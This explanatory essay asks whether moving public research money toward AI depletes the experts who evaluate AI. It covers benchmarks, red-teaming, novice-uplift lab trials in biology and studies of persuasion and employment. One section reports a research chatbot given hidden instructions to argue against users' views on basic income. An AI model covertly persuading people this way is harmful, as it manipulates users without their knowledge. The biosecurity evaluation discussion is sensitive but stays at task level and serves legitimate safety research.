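# Does shifting research funding toward AI erode the expertise needed to evaluate AI?

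## How AI is evaluated, how research is funded, and the argument that links them

AI evaluation is the planned testing or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or what effects it has. Companies rely on evaluations to decide how to release a new system, and governments rely on them to judge its risks. Computer scientists do much of the work, but some of it lies outside their training. Judging whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a virus would succeed in a laboratory calls for a virologist, and studying whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier calls for a psychologist or a sociologist. Such people are domain experts, with research or professional training in the field that an evaluation concerns, as distinct from training in AI.

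Universities train most of the experts needed to evaluate AI, and public grants pay for a large part of university research. If governments shift research money toward AI and away from fields such as virology or sociology, they may end up with more AI to check and fewer people able to check it. Whether that happens depends on how evaluators work and what grants pay for.

### Four forms of evaluation

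The word "evaluation" is used loosely. In the AI industry, "evals" mostly means automated tests, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a methods paper whose glossary sorts the main kinds of evaluation by what each can establish. Four forms are common, and a single product, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice, could go through all of them.

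The simplest method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can use to compare AI systems and people. For the medical chatbot, this could be three hundred exam questions with an answer key. A recent real example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, developed with a US government testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Once the questions exist, running them on another model is easy, and Scale has already run them on about 30. The company keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. A benchmark score describes only the model, so a chatbot may pass the medical exam and still leave its users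 no better at looking after themselves.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, a knowledgeable person uses the system and looks for problems. A doctor might pose as a patient and try to get a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. In biology, testers look at whether a model can plan new experiments, tell promising ideas from poor ones, or serve as a laboratory assistant, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis on how developers imagine the people who might misuse their models. Red-teaming lets the tester follow up on a strange answer, which a benchmark does not. But the outcome depends heavily on who the tester is, and a clean result may only mean that the tester missed something. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that these exercises also tend to stop once harmful text appears, without checking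 what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

An uplift study supplies that comparison through an experiment that measures how well people do a task with and without an AI system. For the medical chatbot, researchers would randomly give half the volunteers the chatbot and the other half a search engine, then count how often each half recognised an emergency. In Zhang's biosecurity example, Scale AI, the non-profit SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading language models and limited a similar group to internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything but the AI, so the AI is the only likely cause of a difference in results. In practice, though, people in the comparison group may secretly use AI, the developer may update the model halfway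 through, and a result from a two-hour task may not hold for a project of several months.

The word "uplift" is also used more loosely. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted DualChem to show how much uplift a novice could get, but Scale tested models answering questions, and no novices took part. From here on, "uplift" always means a difference between people.

Studies of effects in use come last because they need a system already in use. Researchers could follow the medical chatbot into a clinic and see whether patients come in earlier or later, whether it serves some groups worse than others, and how it affects nurses' work. Cause is hard to establish because clinics that adopt a chatbot may differ from those that don't, and those differences could explain why their patients do better. These effects also depend on the setting, so Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025),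 in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, left effects on trust, inequality and employment out of their survey. They counted only properties that evaluators can examine in a model before it is deployed, such as bias in its answers or its energy use.

Evaluators use these four methods for different purposes. A dangerous-capability evaluation asks whether an AI system could help someone cause grave harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A societal-impact evaluation examines a system's effects on people and institutions, in areas such as persuasion, work, discrimination or mental health. Either may begin with a benchmark and move on to experiments with people. Domain experts can take part at any stage by writing the questions, taking the test themselves to set a human score for comparison, or marking the answers.

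### Who does the evaluating

Developers test their own systems, and the larger ones publish results in a "model report" or "system card" when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that many developers have also promised regular tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers know their models best and have access to them first, but they also have a reason not to search too thoroughly for dangers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, observe that a company that finds a danger has to bear the cost of dealing with it, so outside evaluators might be more trustworthy, but they often cannot access the newest models before release.

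Several governments have set up their own institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce, and developers work with it voluntarily. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). When CAISI advertised for collaborators in December 2025, it sought biosecurity experts and structural biologists as well as software engineers.

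Non-profits also evaluate AI. SecureBio writes tests of virology knowledge, RAND has assessed dozens of language models for biological risk, and METR specialises in testing frontier AI systems. Contractors such as Scale AI build evaluations for governments and companies. University researchers publish studies of models already on the market and are especially visible in work on bias and other social effects. Of the 248 sources Reuel and colleagues gathered for their survey that appeared after a model's release, 211 came entirely from people outside the company that made the model.

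These groups overlap a good deal. A contractor and a government institute produced DualChem, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. A contractor, a non-profit and two universities worked together on the biosecurity experiment with novices. An evaluator's legal form is therefore a poor guide to how independent it is. Independent assessment means evaluation by people whom the AI's developer does not employ, direct or prevent from publishing. A university team may or may not meet that definition.

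### How public money reaches a scientist

American research budgets pass through three stages, which news reports often mix up. The request is what the president asks for, the appropriation is what Congress grants, and the award is what an agency gives to researchers. The main agencies funding university science outside defence are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which covers most fields, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which cover medicine and much of biology.

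Each federal agency drafts a budget request, which the White House's budget office revises and folds into the president's annual submission to Congress, according to Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Congress can ignore that request. For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, President Trump sought to cut NSF's budget by more than half, and Congress gave the agency over twice what he had requested. The next request proposed another cut, of nearly 55%, and the closure of NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE), according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies for the study of mind and behaviour. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) describes the president's request as the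 starting point for negotiations. A proposed cut is therefore evidence of what a government wants, but only weak evidence of what laboratories will receive.

People in these debates also cite the authorised amount, a target that Congress sets in a separate law without supplying the money. Actual funding can be far from this target. A 2022 law authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, more than four times the president's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress appropriated roughly half the authorised sum.

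An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), from the government's science statistics office, NCSES, defines as the legal power to enter into commitments that later lead to payments. The agency then invites proposals, usually has other scientists review them, and makes awards, mostly to universities, which pay staff and other expenses. Congress generally appropriates by agency and account rather than by discipline, so officials inside the agency settle much of the division between, say, computer science and sociology. A field can therefore lose awards in a year when its agency's appropriation barely changes. Money can also stall at the agency, and the Congressional Research Service warned in April 2026 that terminated grants, frozen funds and staff cuts could disrupt how agencies spend what Congress had given them.

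Most grant money pays people. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, matched university payroll records to NIH grants and found that employees accounted for 68% of a laboratory's direct spending. The rest went to supplies, travel and payments to partner institutions. Many of these employees are junior. A typical laboratory has one or two professors, who often draw much of their salary from the university, and more students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate), who run the experiments while they train.

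The share of trainees on research payrolls depends on the funding agency. *Federal and Non-Federal Research Funding* (2026), from IRIS, a University of Michigan institute that collects payroll records, counts 132,779 people on research awards at 28 American universities in 2025. Students made up 42.8% of them and faculty 20.5%. The student share was 58.3% on NSF awards and 32.8% on NIH awards, where postgraduate researchers added another 8.9%, bringing the trainee share to 41.7%. In *Who Feels the Pain of Research Budget Cuts?*, published by AAU, an association of research universities, the economist Bruce Weinberg used earlier records of the same kind to describe most people on research projects as trainees, and he expected budget cuts to fall heavily on them.

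NSF and NIH grants go largely to payroll, and a good part of that payroll consists of people who are still becoming experts. The common claim that most of a grant pays junior researchers is roughly right for NSF by headcount. It is less reliable as a claim about money, because an undergraduate who works for a few weeks counts the same as a full-time professor, and IRIS classifies anyone with two roles as a student if one of the roles is student. For NIH, the claim looks doubtful even by headcount. Sattari and colleagues found that when an NIH-funded laboratory receives more money, it mainly adds research staff and faculty time.

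### The argument in seven steps

With this background the worry about budgets can take the form of a chain of premises. After each comes what would refute it.

1. Evaluation needs domain experts. *Refuted if people trained only in AI can build, run and mark the tests just as well.*
2. Evaluators draw these experts from publicly funded fields. *Refuted if most of them come out of industry or privately funded research.*
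3. Public research money is moving from those fields to AI. *Refuted if awards to those fields have held steady, or if awards for AI have not grown.*
4. The move toward AI causes the other fields' loss. *Refuted if those fields would have lost the money anyway.*
5. Lost funding shrinks the expert pool, that is, the people in a field who are qualified for evaluation work, whether or not they do any. *Refuted if scientists without grants keep up their expertise and students keep arriving.*
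6. Nothing else fills the gap. *Refuted if displaced scientists, other funders or AI systems take over the missing work.*
7. So independent assessment weakens. *The step fails if the smaller pool still holds more experts than independent evaluators need.*

The third premise is easy to confuse with the fourth, which claims crowding out, meaning that one field suffered a loss it would have avoided if the money had not gone to another. Spending on AI can rise in the same year that spending on sociology falls, even if the two decisions are unrelated. Award records can establish whether money moved, but showing crowding out also requires some way to tell what the government would otherwise have done with the money.

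The fifth premise doesn't specify how long the damage takes. A virologist who loses a grant this year will still know virology next year. But if laboratories can't afford to take on a student now, there will be one fewer expert in about ten years. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect evaluators to notice no effect for a while.

The conclusion also does not depend on every premise. If the fourth premise were false and the others true, evaluators outside the companies would still run short of experts. The social sciences, for example, might lose their grants for political reasons while AI funding happened to grow. In that case, the shift toward AI would not have caused the shortage, and a smaller AI budget would not bring the experts back.

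## What biologists and chemists contribute to tests of dangerous capabilities

The first premise, that evaluation needs domain experts, looks strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, because few computer scientists have grown a virus or scaled up a chemical reaction. But expertise in these fields has several parts, and an evaluator may need one without the others.

Published facts are the easiest kind of expertise to get, since anyone can look them up in textbooks, papers and databases, though an outsider is more likely to trust a paper that specialists no longer believe. Hands-on laboratory skill is harder to get. It includes keeping cells free of contamination, judging by eye whether they look healthy, and working out why an experiment failed. Researchers call much of this tacit knowledge, because people learn it through practice and struggle to write it down.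 For an untrained person, skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The third kind of expertise is judgement about risk, which means knowing what stops people from causing harm and how far a test result should change an estimate of the danger. This belongs to a separate field, biosecurity, and someone can spend a career growing viruses without studying it.

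### Choosing which abilities to test

Evaluators start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they have to work with and what stands in their way. For an amateur working alone, the main obstacle may be basic laboratory technique, so evaluators would want to know whether an AI system can coach a beginner. A trained team would already have the technique but might be stuck on one difficult design problem, which a test designed for beginners would not cover.

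Knowing where people get stuck takes laboratory skill and judgement about risk, and biologists don't always have that knowledge for chemistry. A pathogen can multiply after release, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much someone has made and spread. Help with producing larger quantities therefore matters more in chemistry, and a team of biologists might not think to test for it.

Developers employ many AI researchers but still go to outsiders for these tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders, including SecureBio and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, wrote or helped write every chemistry and biology benchmark in those reports. This suggests that developers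 think they need outside help, but it doesn't show that their own staff would have done worse.

Evaluators should also decide beforehand which results would alarm them and which would reassure them. This takes judgement about risk more than laboratory skill, and evaluators seem to do it poorly. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would disprove its conclusions about the model.

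### Writing and checking the questions

The best evidence on what happens when experts have too little time comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic fields, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It tests general knowledge and reasoning, not dangerous abilities, but many of its questions are in chemistry and biology. Under its instructions, reviewers did not have to check any answer that would take them more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

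In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's organisers then did their own check and put the figure at 18%, which is still high for an answer key. Experts had reviewed these questions, so the benchmark was short of expert time.

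*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a later and larger check that covered every subject. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to flag suspicious answers, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions as written and corrected another 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, so they labelled each with the type of specialist it would need. About half of the answers in the group that failed the first check were still valid, so these counts do not mean that three quarters of the benchmark was wrong.

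Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, the question itself was sound in over 92% of cases, but the answer was wrong in 38%. A non-specialist reading such a question would see nothing wrong with it. One chemistry question was based on incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions. When the experts used the correct masses, the result matched a well-known lipid.

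Wrong answer keys mostly make AI systems look weaker than they are. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on those questions rose from 14% to 52%. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same kind of error could lead a developer to underestimate what a model knows and release it.

A question with a correct answer can also test the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks may miss if they rely on the charts and pictures that scientists select for papers. For *LabBench* (2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon built 20 tasks from laboratories' own records to get closer to practice. An AI agent receives the information a laboratory had at some point in a project and has to choose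 the next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria, but this is only a rough estimate because there were 20 tasks and each was run once. Nobody could have written these tasks from the literature. They depended on laboratories that had kept records of their decisions and on biologists who verified every task.

### Setting a human score for comparison

A model's score of 60% on a virology test is hard to interpret without virologists' scores for comparison. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

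Specialists contribute to this step mainly by taking the test. Making the comparison fair is a matter of test design. On the virology test in that comparison, the human experts had taken a harder version, which required them to pick out every correct answer, while the model had to find only one. The easier version can also hide progress between models. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on it, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A good statistician or exam designer could spot either problem without knowing any virology.

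In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Four of the experiment's eight sets of tasks also had expert scores for comparison. Developers used to find such scores reassuring, because a model that did worse than experts seemed unlikely to help an attacker much. A member of the team behind the Active Site trial, writing for METR, notes that this reasoning no longer works because AI systems now outscore experts on most of these benchmarks. It is still unclear whether high scores on computer-based tasks translate into success in the laboratory.

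### Designing a laboratory task

To answer that question, evaluators have to put beginners in a real laboratory, and choosing their task is difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran such a test at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The employees tried a common three-day procedure in which bacteria take up a new gene and produce a protein from it. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With ten people, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers presented the study as a pilot.

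Their advice on choosing tasks may be more useful than the result. Most importantly, a task must stay harmless however a beginner gets it wrong, so the designer has to foresee the likely mistakes. The task should also be hard enough that almost nobody succeeds without AI, so that the AI has room to make a difference. It should resemble something a real attacker would have to do, and it should come in separate parts so that one early failure doesn't end the experiment. The researchers should also be able to measure success without relying on an observer's opinion.

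This work draws on laboratory experience. At Los Alamos, a technician first confirmed that the procedure worked with the materials provided, and specialists stood by to help participants who got stuck. Their help kept participants going but also made the task easier, so the results are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do alone. The researchers suspect that finding a task both realistic and hard enough would take an immense amount of trial and error.

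### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences.

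The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to pick out the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

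Three of the five tasks formed the core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers registered the trial before it began, and the main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. The success rates for single tasks below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

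| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76% of the time (p = 0.759). The groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either, although the difference in cell growth was close to significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (80% versus 63%).

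With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, so these numbers don't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues also looked at 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and the AI group got further on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025, now well over a year old, probably gave beginners modest help, possibly none, and a very large effect looks unlikely.

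During the preparation, a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and considered whether publishing the results would be risky. Grading took much less of specialists' time. A machine counted the living cells, another instrument measured the DNA, and a sequencing service read it. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. A non-biologist can check whether at least 85% of a batch's cells are alive, though it takes a biologist to decide that this should count as success.

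Written answers are harder to grade than cell counts, but evaluators can use the same approach. In LabBench, Reilly and colleagues broke each task into 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Experts write criteria like these once, before the test, and don't have to grade each new model's answers. When nobody can write the criteria in advance, as with an original research plan, someone who understands the plan still has to read it.

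### What the experts expected

The researchers misjudged how hard their tasks were. Expert consultation and pilot tests had led them to expect far more successes, and they had planned the size of the trial around completion rates of about 19% and 40%. Cell growth, however, was easier than they expected. It depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet to help them.

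The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) to predict the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group and 30% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The median superforecaster expected 16% and 8%, much closer to the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. The biosecurity experts' medians fell in between. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

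The samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave a p-value of 0.065 for the AI group's success rate, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and 0.179 for the internet group's. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their samples by computer, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. The order is therefore probably real, but a single survey about a single trial can't establish that virologists are poor forecasters in general.

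The virologists' mistake also had less to do with AI than the headline figures suggest. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists' biggest error was thinking that nearly a third of beginners could complete the core tasks with only the internet. Their laboratory experience didn't give them an accurate sense of how beginners would cope, perhaps because people who have done these procedures for years forget how hard they once were.

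That weakens one part of the first premise. Evaluators shouldn't assume that a virologist is the best person to predict how an experiment will turn out or how likely an attack is. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Making such an estimate from a laboratory result requires views about attackers' motives and resources, and people learn little about those from laboratory work.

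### Explaining the result

Field knowledge was more useful after the trial, for working out why AI had helped so little. One natural explanation was that participants lacked tacit knowledge. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work. If that were the only reason, models with better answers might still not help beginners much.

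Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that frequent incorrect advice from the models was another cause (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, the only task in which the AI group did worse.

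If the explanation is a lack of hands-on skill, that lack could protect against misuse for years. If it is bad advice, better models can remove the problem, and by this account they are already doing so. Telling the two apart requires recognising bad advice in the transcripts, which the participants often could not do, so a specialist is hard to replace here with someone who knows only AI or statistics.

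### When the people in the study are experts

Active Site tested only beginners. A trained biologist might get more out of the same model, because experts can ask sharper questions and discard wrong answers. METR's writer expects studies of how much AI helps experts to be much harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be used for both good and harm needs closer oversight.

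A trial with virologists as participants would be hard to staff. The Active Site researchers calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group, and even that turned out to be too few. A trial of the same size with virologists would take 150 of them away from their own work for eight weeks. Experts also differ from one another more than beginners do. A virologist might be a researcher three years out of a doctorate or a professor with two decades at the bench. If one group happened to get more of the professors, their experience could look like an effect of the AI.

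Evaluators could use fewer participants by having each expert do one task with AI and another without it, so that everyone serves as their own comparison. But the two tasks would have to be equally difficult and unfamiliar to everyone, and only other specialists could judge that. If the task is to design something new, there is also no standard procedure to check the work against, so the evaluators need judges who know at least as much as the participants. Unlike a study of novices, which needs experts only as advisers, a study of experts needs them as participants, task designers and judges, and the same person can't fill all three roles.

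Chemistry has received less of this attention. Active Site lists chemical synthesis and PhD-level participants among possible extensions of its method.

### Which steps need a specialist

In biology and chemistry, the first premise is true of some steps of an evaluation but not others. People trained in AI or statistics can run the models, assign participants at random, hide the group assignments from the graders, apply a fixed marking scheme and analyse the data. They may also forecast the results better than virologists. Specialists are hard to replace in choosing the threat, confirming that an answer key is right, designing a laboratory task that is both safe and realistic, and recognising bad advice in a transcript.

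These jobs take very different amounts of specialist time. A small board can advise on a trial with novices, and evaluators can reuse good marking criteria for many models. Checking large benchmarks thoroughly, collecting new human scores and studying expert users take far more time. A shortage of biologists and chemists would therefore probably affect these three kinds of work first, including the studies of the people best able to exploit a capable model.

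## What social scientists contribute to studies of AI's effects on society

Researchers have to study people as well as the model to learn whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, changes their votes or puts them out of work. Those effects depend on who uses the system, for how long, and what they would have done without it. They can't be found by reading the chatbot's answers, although a virologist can judge its laboratory advice that way.

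*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which OpenAI and MIT tried to measure how chatbots affect loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text chatbots, and to personal or other kinds of conversation. Participants who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, but the researchers did not assign the time spent, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), describes loneliness as both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use.

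*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that the trial also had no control group, so any change in loneliness might have happened anyway. The trial could show whether one kind of chatbot was worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

### Defining what to measure

Researchers can't measure loneliness directly, as they can height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Different tests of the same construct should agree with each other, and a test should not agree too closely with tests of something else. For example, if scores on a loneliness questionnaire always matched scores on a depression questionnaire,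 the loneliness questionnaire might be measuring depression.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a kind of measurement problem social scientists already know. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), separates the broad idea, a precise definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. In the ChatGPT trial, the broad idea might be emotional harm and the definition an increase in loneliness. The instrument was an existing questionnaire with answers from 1 to 4, and the measurements were people's scores. In this account, machine-learning researchers tend to go from the broad idea to the instrument without a precise definition. One team could then measure emotional harm by hours of use and another by loneliness, and readers might not notice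 that the teams had measured different things.

Computer scientists can learn the method too. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), experts in machine learning and language processing reviewed 445 articles on AI benchmarks for construct validity and drew up a checklist for improving it.

### A field experiment on persuasion

In most experiments on political persuasion by AI, researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasiveness also reduced accuracy.

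The meaning of such a result depends on the comparison group. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment on immigration in which some participants talked to a chatbot, some watched a short video of a human advocate, and others saw non-political material. Comparing the chatbot with the non-political material tests whether it persuades at all, while comparing it with the advocate tests whether it persuades better than an ordinary campaign video.

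Neither comparison measures how often such conversations happen when nobody is paying for them. To find out, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 of them entered the experiment.

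For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants had a version with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version argued against the participant's own view of the policy whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Everyone else had the ordinary version. At the end, the researchers gave 632 of these people one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while the other participants chatted about autumn.

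Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. In a vote on basic income, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Relative to how much people's opinions vary, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, and the smaller one is barely distinguishable from zero.

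A good engineer could have built this chatbot and still analysed the experiment wrongly. The chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so averaging everyone's final opinions would have let the two effects cancel out. The researchers instead measured how far each person moved toward the side the chatbot argued.

They also had trouble getting the message to people. They had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. Like the virologists who forecast the Active Site trial, they knew the subject well and still predicted poorly. They then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot for every group, because otherwise they couldn't have separated the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of the news. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion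 group had encountered the subject.

Velez and colleagues kept everyone in their randomly assigned group, including the 40% who did not hear the arguments, and then adjusted the result. Comparing only the people who heard the arguments with the control group could have biased the estimate, because people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may have different politics from people who ask it for recipes. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those who heard it, the effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

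Random assignment couldn't make the participants typical of voters. About 51% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of voters in the three states. Dropouts can bias the comparison between groups, for instance if people who find the chatbot pushy stop answering surveys. In this experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey.

The experiment covered one low-profile issue, and the researchers paid people to keep chatting, which probably made persuasion easier than in normal life. But the hidden instructions were deliberately mild, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive. Velez and colleagues also didn't check later whether either effect lasted.

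Someone who runs medical trials would recognise most of these design problems. Medical statisticians therefore share some of the scarce skills that social scientists bring to experiments on people, and AI researchers could get help from either group. Choosing an issue on which opinions might change, and wording questions about it, takes more knowledge of politics.

### Finding causes in employment records

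Nobody can randomly assign AI to half an economy, so economists who study jobs and pay usually work from records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys to official data on pay and hours. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accounting, teaching and software development, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. They randomly varied the reward for taking part to check whether willing respondents differed from reluctant ones, and their findings held up.

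Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar people who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if it did not. These workers had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, but a non-specialist could easily mistake the gap for the value of AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed. They found no effect on average pay by December 2024 and could rule out one larger than 2%.

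This method assumes that the two groups' pay would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. It also misses any effect that reaches both groups equally. If chatbots held down pay equally across a whole occupation, the difference between users and non-users would stay at zero. The researchers looked for such effects and found little sign of them.

More recent American data look worse for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million people a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in other occupations. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

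The size of the gap depends on which other differences between occupations the analyst adjusts for. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap was about 18 percentage points. It halved to 9 when the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. Graduate jobs may have been declining for other reasons, which would be a reason to adjust. But AI may also be affecting graduate jobs in particular, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Statistical software will run either version without flagging a problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as a description and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

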